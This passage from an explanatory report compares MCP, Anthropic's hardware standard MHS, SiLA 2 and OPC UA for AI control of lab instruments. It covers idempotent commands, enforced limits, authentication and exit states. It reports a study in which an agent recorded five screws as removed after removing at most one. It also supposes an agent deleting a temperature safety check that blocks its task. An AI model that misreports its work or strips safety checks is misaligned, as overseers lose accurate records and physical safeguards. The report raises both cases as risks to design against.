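| Enforced limits | Checks in each server's code | Limits that the driver declares and enforces | Moved |

**Choice of model.** Claude is the only model named in the examples in Anthropic's announcement, so the announcement offers no direct evidence that other models do as well. Strands Robots offers some indirect evidence, because its developers can switch an agent to another company's model without changing its tools, which will include devices on an MHS network.

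**Discovery.** MCP's `tools/list` and `server/discover` requests return information about what a server can do, but the client must already have the server's address. An agent on an MHS network should be able to find an incubator that nobody had told it about. That is convenient when a laboratory buys new equipment, but someone has to decide which agents may see which devices.

In both standards, a model learns how to use a tool or device by reading a description of it. This works well for a large model in a data center but less well for a small one inside a machine. In a talk reported by the Agentic AI Foundation, Kierra Dotson, director of AI strategy at the company Further, said that these small models may accept only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. A standard MCP tool definition can use up most of that. A long MHS reference file might cause the same problem, though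 this would matter little if the model runs elsewhere and sends commands to the device.

Dotson also said that MCP assumes a constant connection. A script running in the laboratory could keep an experiment going through an outage, as long as it did not need the model's help before the connection returned.

MCP servers name their own tools, so one calendar's server might offer `find_events` and another `search_calendar`. MHS standardizes the commands, so every device accepts a read or a write. Anthropic has not said whether it also standardizes the names of the settings being read or written. If the same setting is named `target_temperature` on one incubator and `setpoint` on another, a model can read both reference files and use the right name for each, but a script written for the first incubator would fail on the second.

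**Device state.** The July revision of MCP removed sessions, so the protocol no longer requires a server to remember earlier messages. MHS, which Anthropic introduced a month later, has shared state. This is compatible with the MCP change because MHS keeps track of equipment, which stays warm or in motion whether or not anyone sends a message.

The more important difference is that one MCP server can get another's results only through the host, whereas the devices in Janelia's rig read each other's state directly. A rig that depends on close timing needs this direct connection, which MCP omits by design.

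**Physical facts and limits.** An MCP server's author could already write "this arm weighs 30 kg" in a tool's description, or add code that rejects high temperatures. MHS gives such facts a standard place and makes the driver responsible for the limits. Strands Agents adds that devices declare emergency stops and interlocks, which block an action until a condition is met, such as a door being closed. It says agents operate within all of these "by default", which leaves open whether an operator can turn them off.

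### Will MHS do for hardware what MCP did for software?

Alek Kemeny of Anthropic expects MHS to have the same effect on hardware that MCP had on software, as TNW reported. TNW notes that MCP now connects assistants to services such as Gmail and Slack. MCP made these connections easier because a service's owner could write one server that worked with every compatible AI application.

Much of the work on a device can be shared in the same way, but not all of it. Suppose 50 laboratories own the same model of incubator. One driver can serve all of them, just as one MCP server can serve everyone who uses a calendar. But each laboratory must still record details of its own unit, such as which shelf runs warm or what else shares the circuit.

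Hardware also changes more slowly. A software company can put a new MCP server online and reach all its customers the same day. A laboratory may keep a centrifuge for 15 years, and the manufacturer has little reason to write a driver for a model it no longer sells. Many such machines will get MHS support only if their owners, or their owners' agents, write it. Some equipment also lacks a programming interface, which most online services already had when MCP arrived.

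In one respect, MHS attempts more than Kemeny's comparison suggests. SiliconANGLE describes it as replacing many device-specific interfaces with a single one, whereas MCP standardized how applications call tools but left the tools themselves as varied as before. If manufacturers adopt MHS widely, even programmers who don't use AI will have less to learn for each new instrument.

That depends on the manufacturers. MCP had an easier start because Anthropic made it open source on the day it launched, and any developer could write a server without asking permission. *Donating the Model Context Protocol* later announced its transfer to a foundation whose other founding projects include one from OpenAI, an Anthropic competitor. MHS began with a waitlist. In the August announcement, Tecan was adding support to its Fluent pipetting robots, QIAGEN had a working proof of concept on a machine that purifies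 DNA and RNA, Universal Robots planned to add support, and Danaher was "actively exploring" the possibilities. Raspberry Pi had successfully tested a camera driver. None of the entries described a product on sale with MHS built in, so Kemeny's statement is a forecast. The early interest makes it plausible for new equipment from these companies, but there is little evidence yet either way for the older machines that fill most laboratories.

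## Why did Anthropic not just use MCP for hardware?

An MCP server can already wrap a laboratory instrument. If an incubator's maker supplies a programming library, a developer can write a tool called `set_temperature`, put the permitted range in its input schema and note in its description that the top shelf runs warm. Any AI application that supports MCP could then run the incubator. On this view, MHS solves a problem that MCP had already solved and gives manufacturers a second interface to support.

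Researchers made a similar case more than a year before MHS appeared. *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (2025), a paper on manufacturing, calls MCP "highly suitable for dynamic, modular environments" because a model can look up the available operations during a task instead of relying on a prewritten integration.

### What projects have done with MCP alone

*NIMO Controller* (Yoshikawa and Tamura, 2026) describes a robot, built at Japan's National Institute for Materials Science, that mixes food dyes to match a target color. An MCP server controls a small robot arm, an electronic pipette and a camera. The robot can vary the shares of red, yellow and blue in steps of 5%, which allows 231 mixtures. In the published run it tried 11 of them, four at random and seven that a planning algorithm chose based on earlier results. The best match improved during the run. Each mixture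 took about 12 minutes, so the run lasted a little over two hours.

People designed such experiments by dragging blocks on a screen, and the software generated the blocks from the server's list of MCP tools. Yoshikawa and Tamura tested language models separately by asking them to turn written instructions into workflows and comparing the results with the expected tool calls. Two cloud models and some smaller local ones got every workflow right. The dye run is good evidence that MCP can carry an experiment's commands, but weaker evidence about agents, since an algorithm, not a language model, chose each mixture. The system has no authentication, so Yoshikawa and Tamura recommend running it on a private network or through an encrypted connection.

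*RAPID* (Allen, Conway and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results with a robot that unscrews the covers of electric-car batteries. The robot uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework in which programs can call a robot's functions as "services". In one version, an MCP server offered the agent 39 generic ROS services alongside the one it needed. In the other, the researchers gave the agent the same action as a single, explicit tool, without MCP.

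The agent had to remove the last 5 of 68 parts from a battery's cover and update an inventory. It failed in 13 of 30 trials through the MCP server and in none with the explicit tool. In 11 of those failures, the agent recorded all five screws as removed after removing at most one. Even a simple instruction to move the robot 0.2 meters failed in 7 of 60 trials through MCP and in none of 60 with the explicit tool.

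This result does not show that MCP is unsuitable for robots. An MCP server could have offered the same single tool, giving the model much the same description to work from. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that the two versions also differed in how many services the agent had to search. The models were also small, and the smallest failed most often, in 7 of its 10 attempts at the screws. The result is a good reason not to expose every function of a machine for the model to sort through. MHS might have the same problem, because an agent that discovers 40 devices on a laboratory network has a similarly long list to search.

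The most developed MCP design is NUANCE-MCP, a server for electron microscopes described in *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026). The schemas for its 30 tools specify units and physical limits. When an instruction led the agent to request a stage tilt of 95°, the server rejected the call because the limit is 80°, and the agent suggested a tilt within range. The tools work through a common adapter, which is effectively a driver. Each microscope's adapter declares which of 24 groups of functions it supports, while the tools stay the same across manufacturers. The server passed all 120 of its deterministic tests, but these used a simulated microscope, and the design has not yet been proven on a real one.

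MCP has also worked with connected sensors. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) cites a project that used it to link 22 types of sensor to language models, with a response time of about 205 milliseconds. But the project's software needs up to 74 KB of memory, and the smallest microcontrollers, the cheap chips that run many household devices, have only 4 to 8 KB. Yang's protocol uses 0.6 KB on the device, and a nearby computer translates between that protocol and MCP.

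Each of these projects has another software layer between MCP and the machine. Yoshikawa and Tamura's server calls the manufacturers' Python libraries, the battery robot's server calls ROS, and NUANCE-MCP uses its adapter. A laboratory that uses "only MCP" therefore still has to choose or build such a layer, as each of these groups did. The case for MHS depends on whether standardizing that layer is worth the effort.

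### The reasons Anthropic has given

Anthropic's stated reasons include the slow custom integration and scattered operating knowledge described earlier. It also says that even after specialists connect devices, the devices have no common way to share data with an agent or let it operate them safely.

Jonah Cool, head of partnerships and deployment for science at Anthropic, gave another reason when he told Forlini that laboratory equipment often has brittle proprietary software. "We want to avoid vendor lock-in for scientists," he said. Cool also argued, according to TNW, that some research never happens because scientists cannot use the equipment.

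Anthropic has not publicly explained why it built MHS instead of extending MCP. The reasons it gives support having some kind of shared interface, and most apply equally well to MCP. Kemeny says in Buntz, "There's no common way to connect a model to physical equipment," but this overlooks the battery robot, which researchers had described in March 2026.

Lock-in is the best of the stated reasons for going beyond MCP. With MCP, a laboratory can change its AI model without changing its servers. But if two centrifuge makers offer different MCP tools, each saved procedure still works with only one maker's centrifuges.

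Any more specific reason for a separate standard is an inference from what hardware needs and what MCP lacks.

### Common commands for similar devices

MCP leaves tool names and units to each server's author, so one pipetting robot's server might have a `dispense` tool that takes microliters, while another has a `transfer` tool that takes milliliters. A script written for one would fail on the other, and a model that confuses the units would get the volume wrong by a factor of 1,000.

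Manufacturers could fix this with an MCP profile, which is a set of rules for using the protocol in a particular field without changing it. A profile for pipetting robots might require a tool named `dispense` that takes a volume in microliters. NUANCE-MCP is nearly such a profile for electron microscopes. It includes six standard procedures, stored as MCP prompts, for any microscope whose adapter supports the necessary functions. Each procedure first checks what the connected microscope can do, so a missing function causes a clear error at the start instead of halfway through.

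The drawback of MCP profiles is that people have to negotiate one for each kind of device. Unless MHS standardizes the names of settings, people using its two commands would still have to negotiate settings instead of tools, and a script would work better with an MCP profile that has agreed names.

### State that devices share

Strands Agents gives the example of two robot arms, one holding a part while the other drives in the screws. If the first arm's grip slips, the second has to stop at once. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a separate protocol for laboratory instruments, notes that one MCP server cannot send such a warning to another. The warning would have to go through the host, and if the model had to make the decision, the command to stop could arrive seconds late.

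A developer can work around this by putting both arms behind one server, as Yoshikawa and Tamura did with their arm, pipette and camera. Devices can then share values in the server's memory. This is a good solution for a small setup that rarely changes. It would suit Janelia's microscope rig less well, because one server would need code for all seven vendors' programs, and someone would have to revise it whenever a vendor changed its interface.

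Another workaround is for one device's program to act as an MCP client of another's, but this may be too slow. *ROSClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for controlling ROS robots with language models, reports 5 to 10 milliseconds of overhead for its robot connection. If an MCP exchange also took 5 milliseconds, a microscope stage moving at 10 mm per second would travel 0.05 mm, more than the width of most cells, before the camera's software received its position. The software could then label an image with the wrong location.

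Programs that share memory on one computer avoid this delay. MCP could in principle add a direct link between servers, but that would either weaken the privacy that comes from keeping servers apart or require an exception for equipment. Shared state is therefore the strongest of the inferred reasons for a separate layer.

### Loops that outrun the model

A language model is too slow to steer a moving machine. In the *ROSClaw* tests, models took an average of 1.3 to 2.3 seconds per turn. A robot arm moving at 25 cm per second covers 33 to 58 cm in that time, so a model could not steer it around a person who stepped in the way.

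Replacing MCP would barely change this. When the model takes more than a second and the connection takes 5 to 10 milliseconds, even an instantaneous connection would shorten each turn by less than 1%. The solution is to keep the model out of the fast loop, and projects that use MCP already do so in several ways:

- Yoshikawa and Tamura's agent can write a complete workflow, which ordinary software then runs without calling the model at each step.
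- NUANCE-MCP offers long-running jobs. The agent starts an analysis, checks on it and collects the results, and the analysis keeps updating in the meantime.
- On the battery robot, the arm's built-in controller presses down with a force of 10 newtons and follows each screw upward as it comes loose.

MHS code files serve the same purpose. They may be easier to write because a script can use the same two commands for every device, but speed alone is not a reason to prefer MHS to MCP.

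### A lost reply and a double dose

A dropped connection can do more lasting damage in a lab than in software, because nobody can restore a spoiled sample from a backup. Suppose an agent sends one command to set an incubator to 37 °C and another to dispense 50 microliters (µL) of a drug into a well. The devices carry out both, but the connection drops before their replies arrive. The agent can't tell whether the commands failed or only the replies did, so it sends both again. The incubator stays at 37 °C, but the well can end up with twice the intended dose.

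| Command | After the first attempt | After the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Set the target to 37 °C | Target is 37 °C | Target is 37 °C |
| Dispense 50 µL | Well has received 50 µL | Well has received 100 µL |
| Dispense 50 µL, labeled `dose-17` | Well has received 50 µL | Well has received 50 µL |
| Set the total dispensed to 50 µL | Well has received 50 µL | Well has received 50 µL |

A command is idempotent if carrying it out twice has the same effect as carrying it out once. Setting a target temperature is idempotent, but dispensing a volume is not. If a command to add 50 µL of a drug to a well holding 150 µL of sample is carried out twice, the drug makes up 40% of the mixture (100 of 250 µL) instead of the intended 25% (50 of 200 µL). The agent's record may still show a single 50 µL dose, in which case the researchers would attribute the effects of a larger dose to a smaller one.

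Under MCP's current rules, the repeated call has a new identifier, so the server cannot distinguish it from a request for a second dose. Yang's protocol lets a device's description mark a command as idempotent, and MCP's tool annotations include an optional hint that does the same. Such a mark can stop an agent from repeating `dispense` automatically, but it does not show whether the first dose reached the well.

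The label in the table's third row solves this. The client gives each dose a unique key, and the server keeps a list of the keys it has completed. If `dose-17` arrives again, the server returns the original result without dispensing more liquid. The approach in the fourth row might suit MHS, since it uses only a write. The agent sets the total volume the device should have dispensed, so repeating the command changes nothing. For a second dose of 50 µL, the agent sets the total to 100 µL. Anthropic has not said whether MHS uses either method.

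Neither method needs a new standard. An MCP server developer can add a key to the `dispense` tool's inputs today, and a profile could require one. But the driver is a better place to check the key, because a script or a typed command could also repeat the dispense. Even then, the power might fail after the pump moves but before the driver saves the key. When the driver restarts, it should report that the outcome is unknown, and someone will have to look at the well.

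### Dotson's case for extending MCP

Kierra Dotson, whose concerns about small models and dropped connections were discussed earlier, wants to adapt MCP instead of replacing it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Was Designed for the Cloud. The Edge Has Different Rules* sets out her proposals for "edge" settings such as factories and vehicles, where the AI runs on or near the equipment.

Dotson first proposes replacing JSON text with protocol buffers, a compact binary format from Google. She estimates that this would shrink a typical tool call from 2–5 KB to about 200 bytes. On a slow radio link that carries 100 kilobits per second, a 5 KB message takes 0.4 seconds to send and a 200-byte message takes 0.016. A client and server would use the binary format if both supported it and fall back to JSON otherwise.

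The starting figure in Dotson's estimate looks high for a simple command. Yang puts a minimal MCP call at about 180 bytes, and the request about the dentist appointment is about 260 bytes without spaces. Calls that carry long text or data will be larger, but for `dispense` the binary format would save far less than Dotson estimates. It also wouldn't free any room in a small model's input, because the model would receive the same decoded text as before.

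Dotson would have the client save each call on its own device before sending it, so that a dropped connection doesn't erase the call. In her example, a factory's Wi-Fi fails for half a second just as a model is reporting a defect. MCP would lose the report, but with her change the client could send the saved call when the connection returns, over MQTT, a messaging protocol designed for unreliable networks. Dotson would also add session identifiers and sequence numbers to MCP, so a device that had been asleep for 20 minutes could recover the notifications it missed.

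Saved calls work well for reports, which are still useful when they arrive late. A saved physical command needs an expiry time, because if "close the gripper" arrives 20 minutes late, someone's hand could be in the way. It also needs a key that stops it from running twice and giving a double dose. The session proposal conflicts with the July 2026 revision, which removed sessions and the recovery of lost messages from the core protocol. Either idea would now fit better as an optional extension.

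Dotson also wants servers to list only the tools that suit the current task, perhaps 8 instead of 50. The battery robot's failures support this idea, though the number of services was not the only difference in that comparison. A host can do much of this without changing MCP by leaving irrelevant tools out of the model's input. Another proposal is for servers to send a short fingerprint of their data first, so that a client can skip the download if nothing has changed. That would save a lot of traffic for a large calibration file, but the fingerprint could be longer than a single temperature reading.

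Her last proposal concerns video. A factory that must reject defective parts within milliseconds cannot wait for a distant server to process the footage. Even in this extended version of MCP, Dotson would therefore bypass the protocol for video, sending frames directly from the camera to a vision model on site. Only the model's finding would go to an MCP server, which would then trigger the arm that removes the part.

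The Foundation's account describes no working implementation of these proposals. Dotson expects incompatible binary versions of MCP to appear within two or three years, whether or not the official specification adopts the idea.

### Which needs call for a new layer?

Zhu and colleagues claim that an MCP tool schema cannot express physical units, calibration or the need for exclusive use of an instrument. NUANCE-MCP is a counterexample for units, and a tool's results could include a calibration date. Exclusive use is harder to ensure. A profile could define `reserve` and `release` tools, but a reservation recorded only on the MCP server would not stop a colleague's script from moving the same arm. LAP makes reservations part of the protocol, but it has not been implemented yet.

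| Need | What could meet it |
|---|---|
| The same commands on similar devices | MCP profile |
| Units, ranges and operating notes | MCP profile |
| Protection against repeated commands | MCP profile, if every command goes through MCP |
| Work faster than the model | Workflows or long-running jobs, started through MCP |
| Calls that survive a lost connection | MCP extension |
| Exclusive use of an instrument | Layer beneath MCP, if people also use scripts |
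| Devices too small to run MCP | Separate protocol, with a computer that translates |
| Fast data sharing between devices | Layer beneath MCP |

A laboratory with one agent and a few slow instruments could manage well with a good MCP profile. Another layer is easiest to justify for a rig like Janelia's, where devices must exchange data quickly and people control them by several routes. Yoshikawa and Tamura suggest a similar division for their own system, with MHS or an older equipment standard handling fine control and MCP handling the experiment as a whole.

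Anthropic may also have wanted to move faster than MCP's new governance allows. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, and a change to the core protocol could affect all of them. With a separate standard, Anthropic can revise the design during the preview without asking the owners of those servers. This is a guess, and weak on its own, because MCP allows optional extensions that existing servers can ignore.

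## Why not use an existing hardware standard, or none?

Laboratories have had a standard for integrating devices, SiLA 2, since 2018, and factories have had one, OPC UA, since 2006. Both let software find a device on a network, read a structured description of its functions and operate it. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* says that until now there has been "no standardized way to integrate" laboratory and factory devices, which is wrong if taken literally. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention SiLA 2 or OPC UA.

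The weaker claim that no standard covers most equipment is easier to defend. According to noze, for example, Carnegie Mellon's robot arm and plate reader had no conventional programming interface, and its pipetting robot accepted commands only through an older Windows scripting system. Neither standard would have helped there until somebody wrote new drivers.

### SiLA 2 in the laboratory

SiLA stands for Standardization in Lab Automation, and a not-for-profit consortium maintains the standard, according to the documentation of SiLA 2 Manager, a program for managing SiLA devices. In SiLA 2, an instrument acts as a server that offers "features", each covering one aspect of what it does. CETONI's *SiLA 2 Add-on*, an instrument maker's manual, explains that a feature contains properties, which are values such as the current temperature, and commands, which are actions the device can carry out.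 An XML file describes each feature. For an incubator, a much simplified version might look like this:

```xml
<Feature>
  <Identifier>TemperatureController</Identifier>
  <Property>
    <Identifier>CurrentTemperature</Identifier>
  </Property>
  <Command>
    <Identifier>SetTemperature</Identifier>
    <Description>Warm or cool the chamber to a target</Description>
    <Parameter>
      <Identifier>Target</Identifier>
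      <Unit>°C</Unit>
      <MinimalInclusive>4</MinimalInclusive>
      <MaximalInclusive>45</MaximalInclusive>
    </Parameter>
  </Command>
</Feature>
```

The unit and the two bounds are "constraints", and UniteLabs' *Data Types* lists others, such as a fixed set of permitted values. When the incubator joins a network, its server broadcasts its presence through mDNS, a method many office printers also use, according to NuGet's *SiLA2.Core 10.2.5*, the documentation for a version of SiLA 2 in the programming language C#. Every SiLA 2 server must include a basic service that lists its features and returns the XML file for any of them, so a client can learn to use a device it has never encountered. If the client then requests 60 °C, the server can check the value against the constraints and return an error.

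SiLA 2 also settles some questions that Anthropic has left open about MHS. A standard lock feature gives one user exclusive control of a device. Other features pause or cancel a run, or simulate it without the hardware. When a server accepts a long-running command, it returns an identifier that the client can use to check progress. An agent that loses its connection after receiving the identifier can therefore find out whether a dose went in. If the connection drops before the identifier arrives, the agent risks giving the dose twice, as it does with MCP.

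SiLA 2 lets manufacturers write their own features, so two incubators may still use different names for the same action. Other software is also needed to combine devices into a workflow.

The best available adoption figures come from SLAS, the Society for Laboratory Automation and Screening, which asks visitors to its website to rate standards from 1 to 5. SiLA scores 4 for adoption and 3 for vendor support, which means major manufacturers have adopted it but many others have not. SLAS does not say how many people voted, so these are rough impressions. Ordinary web interfaces score 5 for adoption, but each manufacturer chooses its own commands for them, which is the problem Anthropic describes.

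### OPC UA and its laboratory model

OPC UA (OPC Unified Architecture) is the main equivalent in industry. The nonprofit OPC Foundation maintains it, and it is also an international standard, IEC 62541. The Foundation had 1,022 members in late 2025, according to its president, Hoppe (2025). Its board includes Siemens, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and Amazon Web Services is also adding MHS support to Strands Robots. Membership does not show how many machines use the standard, but Hoppe also cites large users, including Philip Morris International, which worked with its suppliers on a mandatory OPC UA model for tobacco machinery.

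An OPC UA server presents a device as a tree of nodes. The OPC Foundation's *General information on LADS and OPC UA* explains that a variable node represents a value that a client can read or write, and a method node represents a function it can call. Reading and writing are therefore not new in MHS. Each object also has a type that fixes the names of its parts, so a program that knows the type can find the same part on any manufacturer's machine.

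Industry groups define these types in "companion specifications", and the one for laboratories is the Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS). The OPC Foundation's *Scope* names two German industry associations, Spectaris and VDMA, as co-developers of LADS. LADS describes each device in a hardware view and a functional view. For a centrifuge, the hardware view covers parts such as the lid and rotor, along with their maintenance records. The functional view covers what the centrifuge can do, the programs it can run and its current state. A client can upload a program, start it, follow the current step and collect the results.

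Under MHS, one incubator may call its temperature setting `target_temperature` while another calls it `setpoint`. LADS partly solves this problem. The OPC Foundation's *AnalogControlFunctionType ObjectType Definition* requires a LADS function that controls a numerical quantity to have a `CurrentValue` and a `TargetValue`, so both incubators would use those names. But if an incubator controls both temperature and humidity, a script still has to work out which `TargetValue` is for temperature.

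This gap exists because the LADS working group decided against a separate model for each kind of instrument. According to the OPC Foundation's description of the project, the number of models would have become unmanageable. A later part of LADS may link each function to a shared dictionary of scientific terms, and the OPC Foundation's *Breakthrough in Smarter Labs* (2025) reports that such a link was successfully demonstrated at a hackathon. MHS also uses generic commands instead of detailed models, and will need a similar way to show what each value means.

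OPC UA handles limits less consistently than SiLA 2. A variable can have a unit and a permitted range, but the response to a value outside that range can depend on the server's configuration. Beckhoff, which makes industrial controllers, documents a setting for this in *AnalogItemType*.

LADS came out in January 2024, according to SLAS's *OPC UA LADS*, and scores only 1 each for adoption and vendor support. When the project began, its working group wrote that laboratories had "no comprehensive, efficient and robust solution" for connecting their devices. That supports Anthropic's complaint, and the low scores suggest that LADS has not yet changed the situation much.

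### Things, robots and pipettes

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the Web of Things Thing Description, a format for describing a device in a JSON file. The file lists the device's properties, actions and events, with units, ranges and the network address for each. A manufacturer can often write one for an existing product without changing the product's own interface. The file can also mark an action as idempotent, so a client can tell whether it is safe to repeat. The file only describes the device, so the device's software still has to enforce any limits.

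ROS 2 is the current generation of the Robot Operating System, the framework used by the battery robot in the previous section. Its programs find each other automatically on a local network and exchange data streams, quick requests and long-running "actions" that report progress. A robot usually comes with a description file that records the mass of each part and the limits on each joint's position, speed and force. Anthropic gives the weight of a robot arm as an example of a fact that an agent may not find in code, but ROS has long had a standard place for it. Whether the joint limits are enforced depends on the robot's controller.

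PyLabRobot is an open-source Python library for pipetting robots. A researcher writes the code for a transfer once, and the library translates it for machines from several manufacturers. It can also track how much liquid each well should contain and block attempts to draw more than that, which a fixed maximum cannot do. SLAS gives the project 4 for activity but 1 for adoption and 1 for vendor support, so manufacturers have not taken it up.

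| Standard | Discovery | Machine-readable description | Plain-language operating knowledge | Enforced limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLA 2 | Automatic on a local network | XML file for each feature | Descriptions of features and commands | Server can check declared constraints |
| OPC UA with LADS | Through discovery servers | Typed tree of nodes | Optional description of each node | Depend on the server's configuration |
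| Web of Things | Directories or direct links | JSON file | Optional descriptions | Left to the device |
| ROS 2 | Automatic on a local network | Typed messages and a robot description file | Optional notes on settings | Ranges for settings; joint limits depend on the controller |
| PyLabRobot | None; the user's code names the machine | Python classes | Documentation | Some checks in the library |
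| MHS | Automatic, but mechanism unpublished | Reference file, but format unpublished | Tags | Driver checks declared limits |

### Is MHS one standard too many?

The table partly supports the charge that MHS duplicates existing standards. A manufacturer that maintains interfaces for SiLA 2, OPC UA and MHS has to test three sets of code whenever a product changes. Tecan may soon be in a similar position. It is adding MHS to its Fluent robots, and a contributor to the online discussion *Software standards for instrument interoperability?* reported that the company was also starting to build SiLA 2 into its instruments.

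The older standards also have a track record that MHS lacks. OPC UA divides its functions into profiles that companies can test and certify, and Hoppe says it has had no compatibility breaks since 2006. MCP dropped its original handshake within two years. Long-term compatibility matters to a laboratory that expects to keep a centrifuge for 15 years.

In defense of MHS, noze argues that an MHS device description is "written to be read by a model" and includes the safety limits, whereas older standards were meant to let two machines communicate. This is right about the purpose but overstates the difference, because a language model can easily read the incubator's XML file above, which already contains the limits.

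SiLA 2 has a standard place for everything in the incubator's imaginary MHS reference file except the advice about warm-up time and the warm top shelf. OPC UA comes close to having a place even for that advice, because LADS lets a server make a node's description editable, and a technician could write "the top shelf runs a degree warm" there.

MHS therefore mainly adds a practice. It encourages users to record what they know, offers an agent to interview them, and turns the answers into a file that other agents will look for. This is useful because few people fill in an optional description field that no program reads. But the SiLA Consortium or the OPC Foundation could have added the same practice to an existing standard.

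The stronger argument for MHS is that it can work on top of the other standards. In the earlier layer diagram, SiLA 2 or OPC UA would replace the manufacturer's own commands, and an MHS driver would translate between that standard and MHS. Every SiLA 2 server can describe itself, so one generic driver could in principle work with all of them. The C# project already has a component that builds a client for an unfamiliar device at runtime.

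Suppose a laboratory has 20 instruments, of which 8 support SiLA 2, 4 support OPC UA and 8 have only their manufacturers' interfaces. Two generic drivers would cover the first 12, so the laboratory would need 10 drivers instead of 20. If all 20 supported SiLA 2, one driver would be enough, but then MHS would add little beyond the operating notes. The extra layer is most useful in laboratories with mixed equipment, as most probably have.

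The translation could still lose information. SiLA 2 has locks and progress reports, and LADS tracks the state of each program, but the public accounts of MHS describe only reads, writes and shared values. A driver could present progress as a value to read. But if the driver left out the lock, an agent might move an arm that somebody else had reserved.

Anthropic has not announced a driver for either standard. Until one exists, MHS complements them only in principle, and manufacturers have good reason to see it as a competitor.

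### The older standards meet MCP

Neither the SiLA Consortium nor the OPC Foundation appears to have commented publicly on MHS. In April 2026, well before Anthropic's announcement, the OPC Foundation (2026) said it would convert more than 430 companion specifications into forms that AI systems can search, including through MCP. Holger Kenn, who leads its AI working group, argued that agents need to be at least as reliable as existing engineering methods, and that the OPC standard's shared definitions would help.

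The June edition of the OPC Foundation's *Presidential Welcome* (2026) announced an MCP server that lets an agent look up specifications in the foundation's online reference but does not connect the agent to a machine. The same newsletter describes a demonstration in which an AI used MCP to get live readings from a pH meter that supports OPC UA. Prosys OPC's *Prosys Forge 2026.1 Released* advertises a commercial product with an MCP interface that connects agents to OPC UA data. These examples involve reading data, which is much less risky than moving an arm.

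*SiLA MCP Server*, an independent project listed in the Glama directory, goes further and lets an agent execute commands on a laboratory device. But it requires the device's server to offer a web interface with particular addresses, whereas SiLA 2 uses gRPC. An ordinary SiLA 2 instrument would therefore need another adapter first. Glama has no ready-to-run release of the project.

Some instrument makers also see the older standards as a basis for AI. The microscope maker ZEISS calls interoperability standards "foundational to AI-enabled R&D" and uses SiLA as its example. A laboratory whose instruments already support SiLA 2 may get AI control sooner with a good MCP bridge than by waiting for MHS.

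### Why have a standard at all?

The opposite objection is that capable agents make any such standard unnecessary. If an agent can read a manual and write the code to control a device, a custom adapter takes much less work. At Carnegie Mellon, the drivers and the software to coordinate them took about eight hours, despite the awkward interfaces. A shared interface that replaces 100 adapters with 25 implementations, as calculated earlier, saves much less work if an agent can write each adapter in an afternoon.

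The essay by Isola, a researcher at MIT, describes a future in which this might happen. Today, engineers usually build a robot's intelligence for that particular robot and run it on board. Isola expects that a general model in the cloud could instead use many robots as tools, from cars to factory arms, without new sensors or processors. At most, a robot would need a software update to give the model access to its sensors and motors. Isola does not argue against standards, but a reader could easily conclude from the essay that any documented interface will do.

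One careful user with one slow instrument doesn't need a hardware standard. An agent can write a script for the incubator, and a text file can hold the note about the top shelf. A shared driver becomes more valuable as the number of users, devices and possible accidents grows.

One reason to use a standard is that an agent that writes its own adapter also writes the safety checks, and can remove them. Suppose its script rejects temperatures above 45 °C and a later task calls for 50 °C. The agent may treat the check as a bug and delete it. A driver that the agent cannot edit will keep rejecting the request. Isola warns in the essay that control by a language model may be less reliable than control by established robotic systems. MHS protects the safety checks only if the laboratory locks the driver, which is easy to forget when an agent wrote it.

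A shared driver also makes mistakes easier to correct. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making a serious error, such as confusing two units, each time it writes a driver for a certain pump. If 50 laboratories each have an agent write one, there is a 64% chance that at least one laboratory gets a faulty driver (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If they share one driver, the chance is 2%, but an error affects all 50. The expected number of affected laboratories is one in both cases. With a shared driver, however, all 50 laboratories can test the same code, and when one finds the fault, a single correction fixes it for everyone.

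Separate adapters also cause trouble when several programs use the same equipment. Two agents with their own scripts could send an arm to different positions, and neither script would have a record of the other's command. The agents need a shared place to reserve the arm or check its state.

Better agents also weaken the case against MHS. If they can easily write drivers, they can also write the code that translates between MHS, SiLA 2 and OPC UA, so an additional standard is less of a burden on manufacturers than it once was. But the benefits of a shared driver are not specific to MHS. A SiLA 2 server can also enforce limits and reserve a device for one user, and a correction to it can help every laboratory that owns the same model of device.

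## How do the safety rules change when a command moves a machine?

MCP's safety rules mostly concern who may call a tool and whether a person has agreed to the call. MCP has no rules for the other questions a robot arm raises, such as how fast it may move and who is standing next to it. MHS deals with some of these in the device's driver, where a limit applies no matter which model sends the command.

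### Who may call a tool

Remote MCP servers can control access through OAuth 2.1, a version of the login system behind "Sign in with Google" buttons. Suppose a laboratory controls its incubators through an MCP server. When a researcher's client contacts the server without credentials, the server directs it to a login service. The researcher logs in and approves access, and the service issues a token, a string that the client attaches to every later call. The server checks the token before it runs a tool.

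Each token is valid for only one server. rohitraj.tech's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026), a developer's guide, lists this "token-audience binding" among the specification's requirements. If one token worked on every server, a malicious calendar server could operate the incubators with the token a client had sent it.

The guide also describes a June 2026 addition that lets a company's login system grant access to every approved server when an employee signs in. This makes it easy to revoke access when someone leaves. But the same login could give an employee access to both a calendar and a centrifuge, unless an administrator keeps the two separate. The July revision tightened authorization further, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

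These access checks don't catch a bad value. A researcher who is allowed to set the incubator's temperature can request 60 °C instead of 37 °C. The token also protects only the MCP route, so a script that calls the driver directly bypasses the check. Some servers have no login, including the one that ran the food-dye robot in Japan.

Withdrawing permission is harder with a machine than with software. If a token expires while an agent is editing a calendar, the server rejects the next call and no harm follows. If it expires while a robot arm is holding a plate of samples over an incubator, rejecting the next call leaves the arm there, and cutting power to the gripper might drop the plate. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that automation teams must define approved exit states for when a robot loses authorization.

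In a system at the University of Washington, an agent monitors a qPCR run, which copies DNA through repeated heating and cooling. If the researcher decides to stop, the agent halts the reaction and puts the instrument in an exit state that holds the sample at 4 °C. MCP has no standard way to declare an exit state, so the driver or the device has to provide one.

### When a person has to agree

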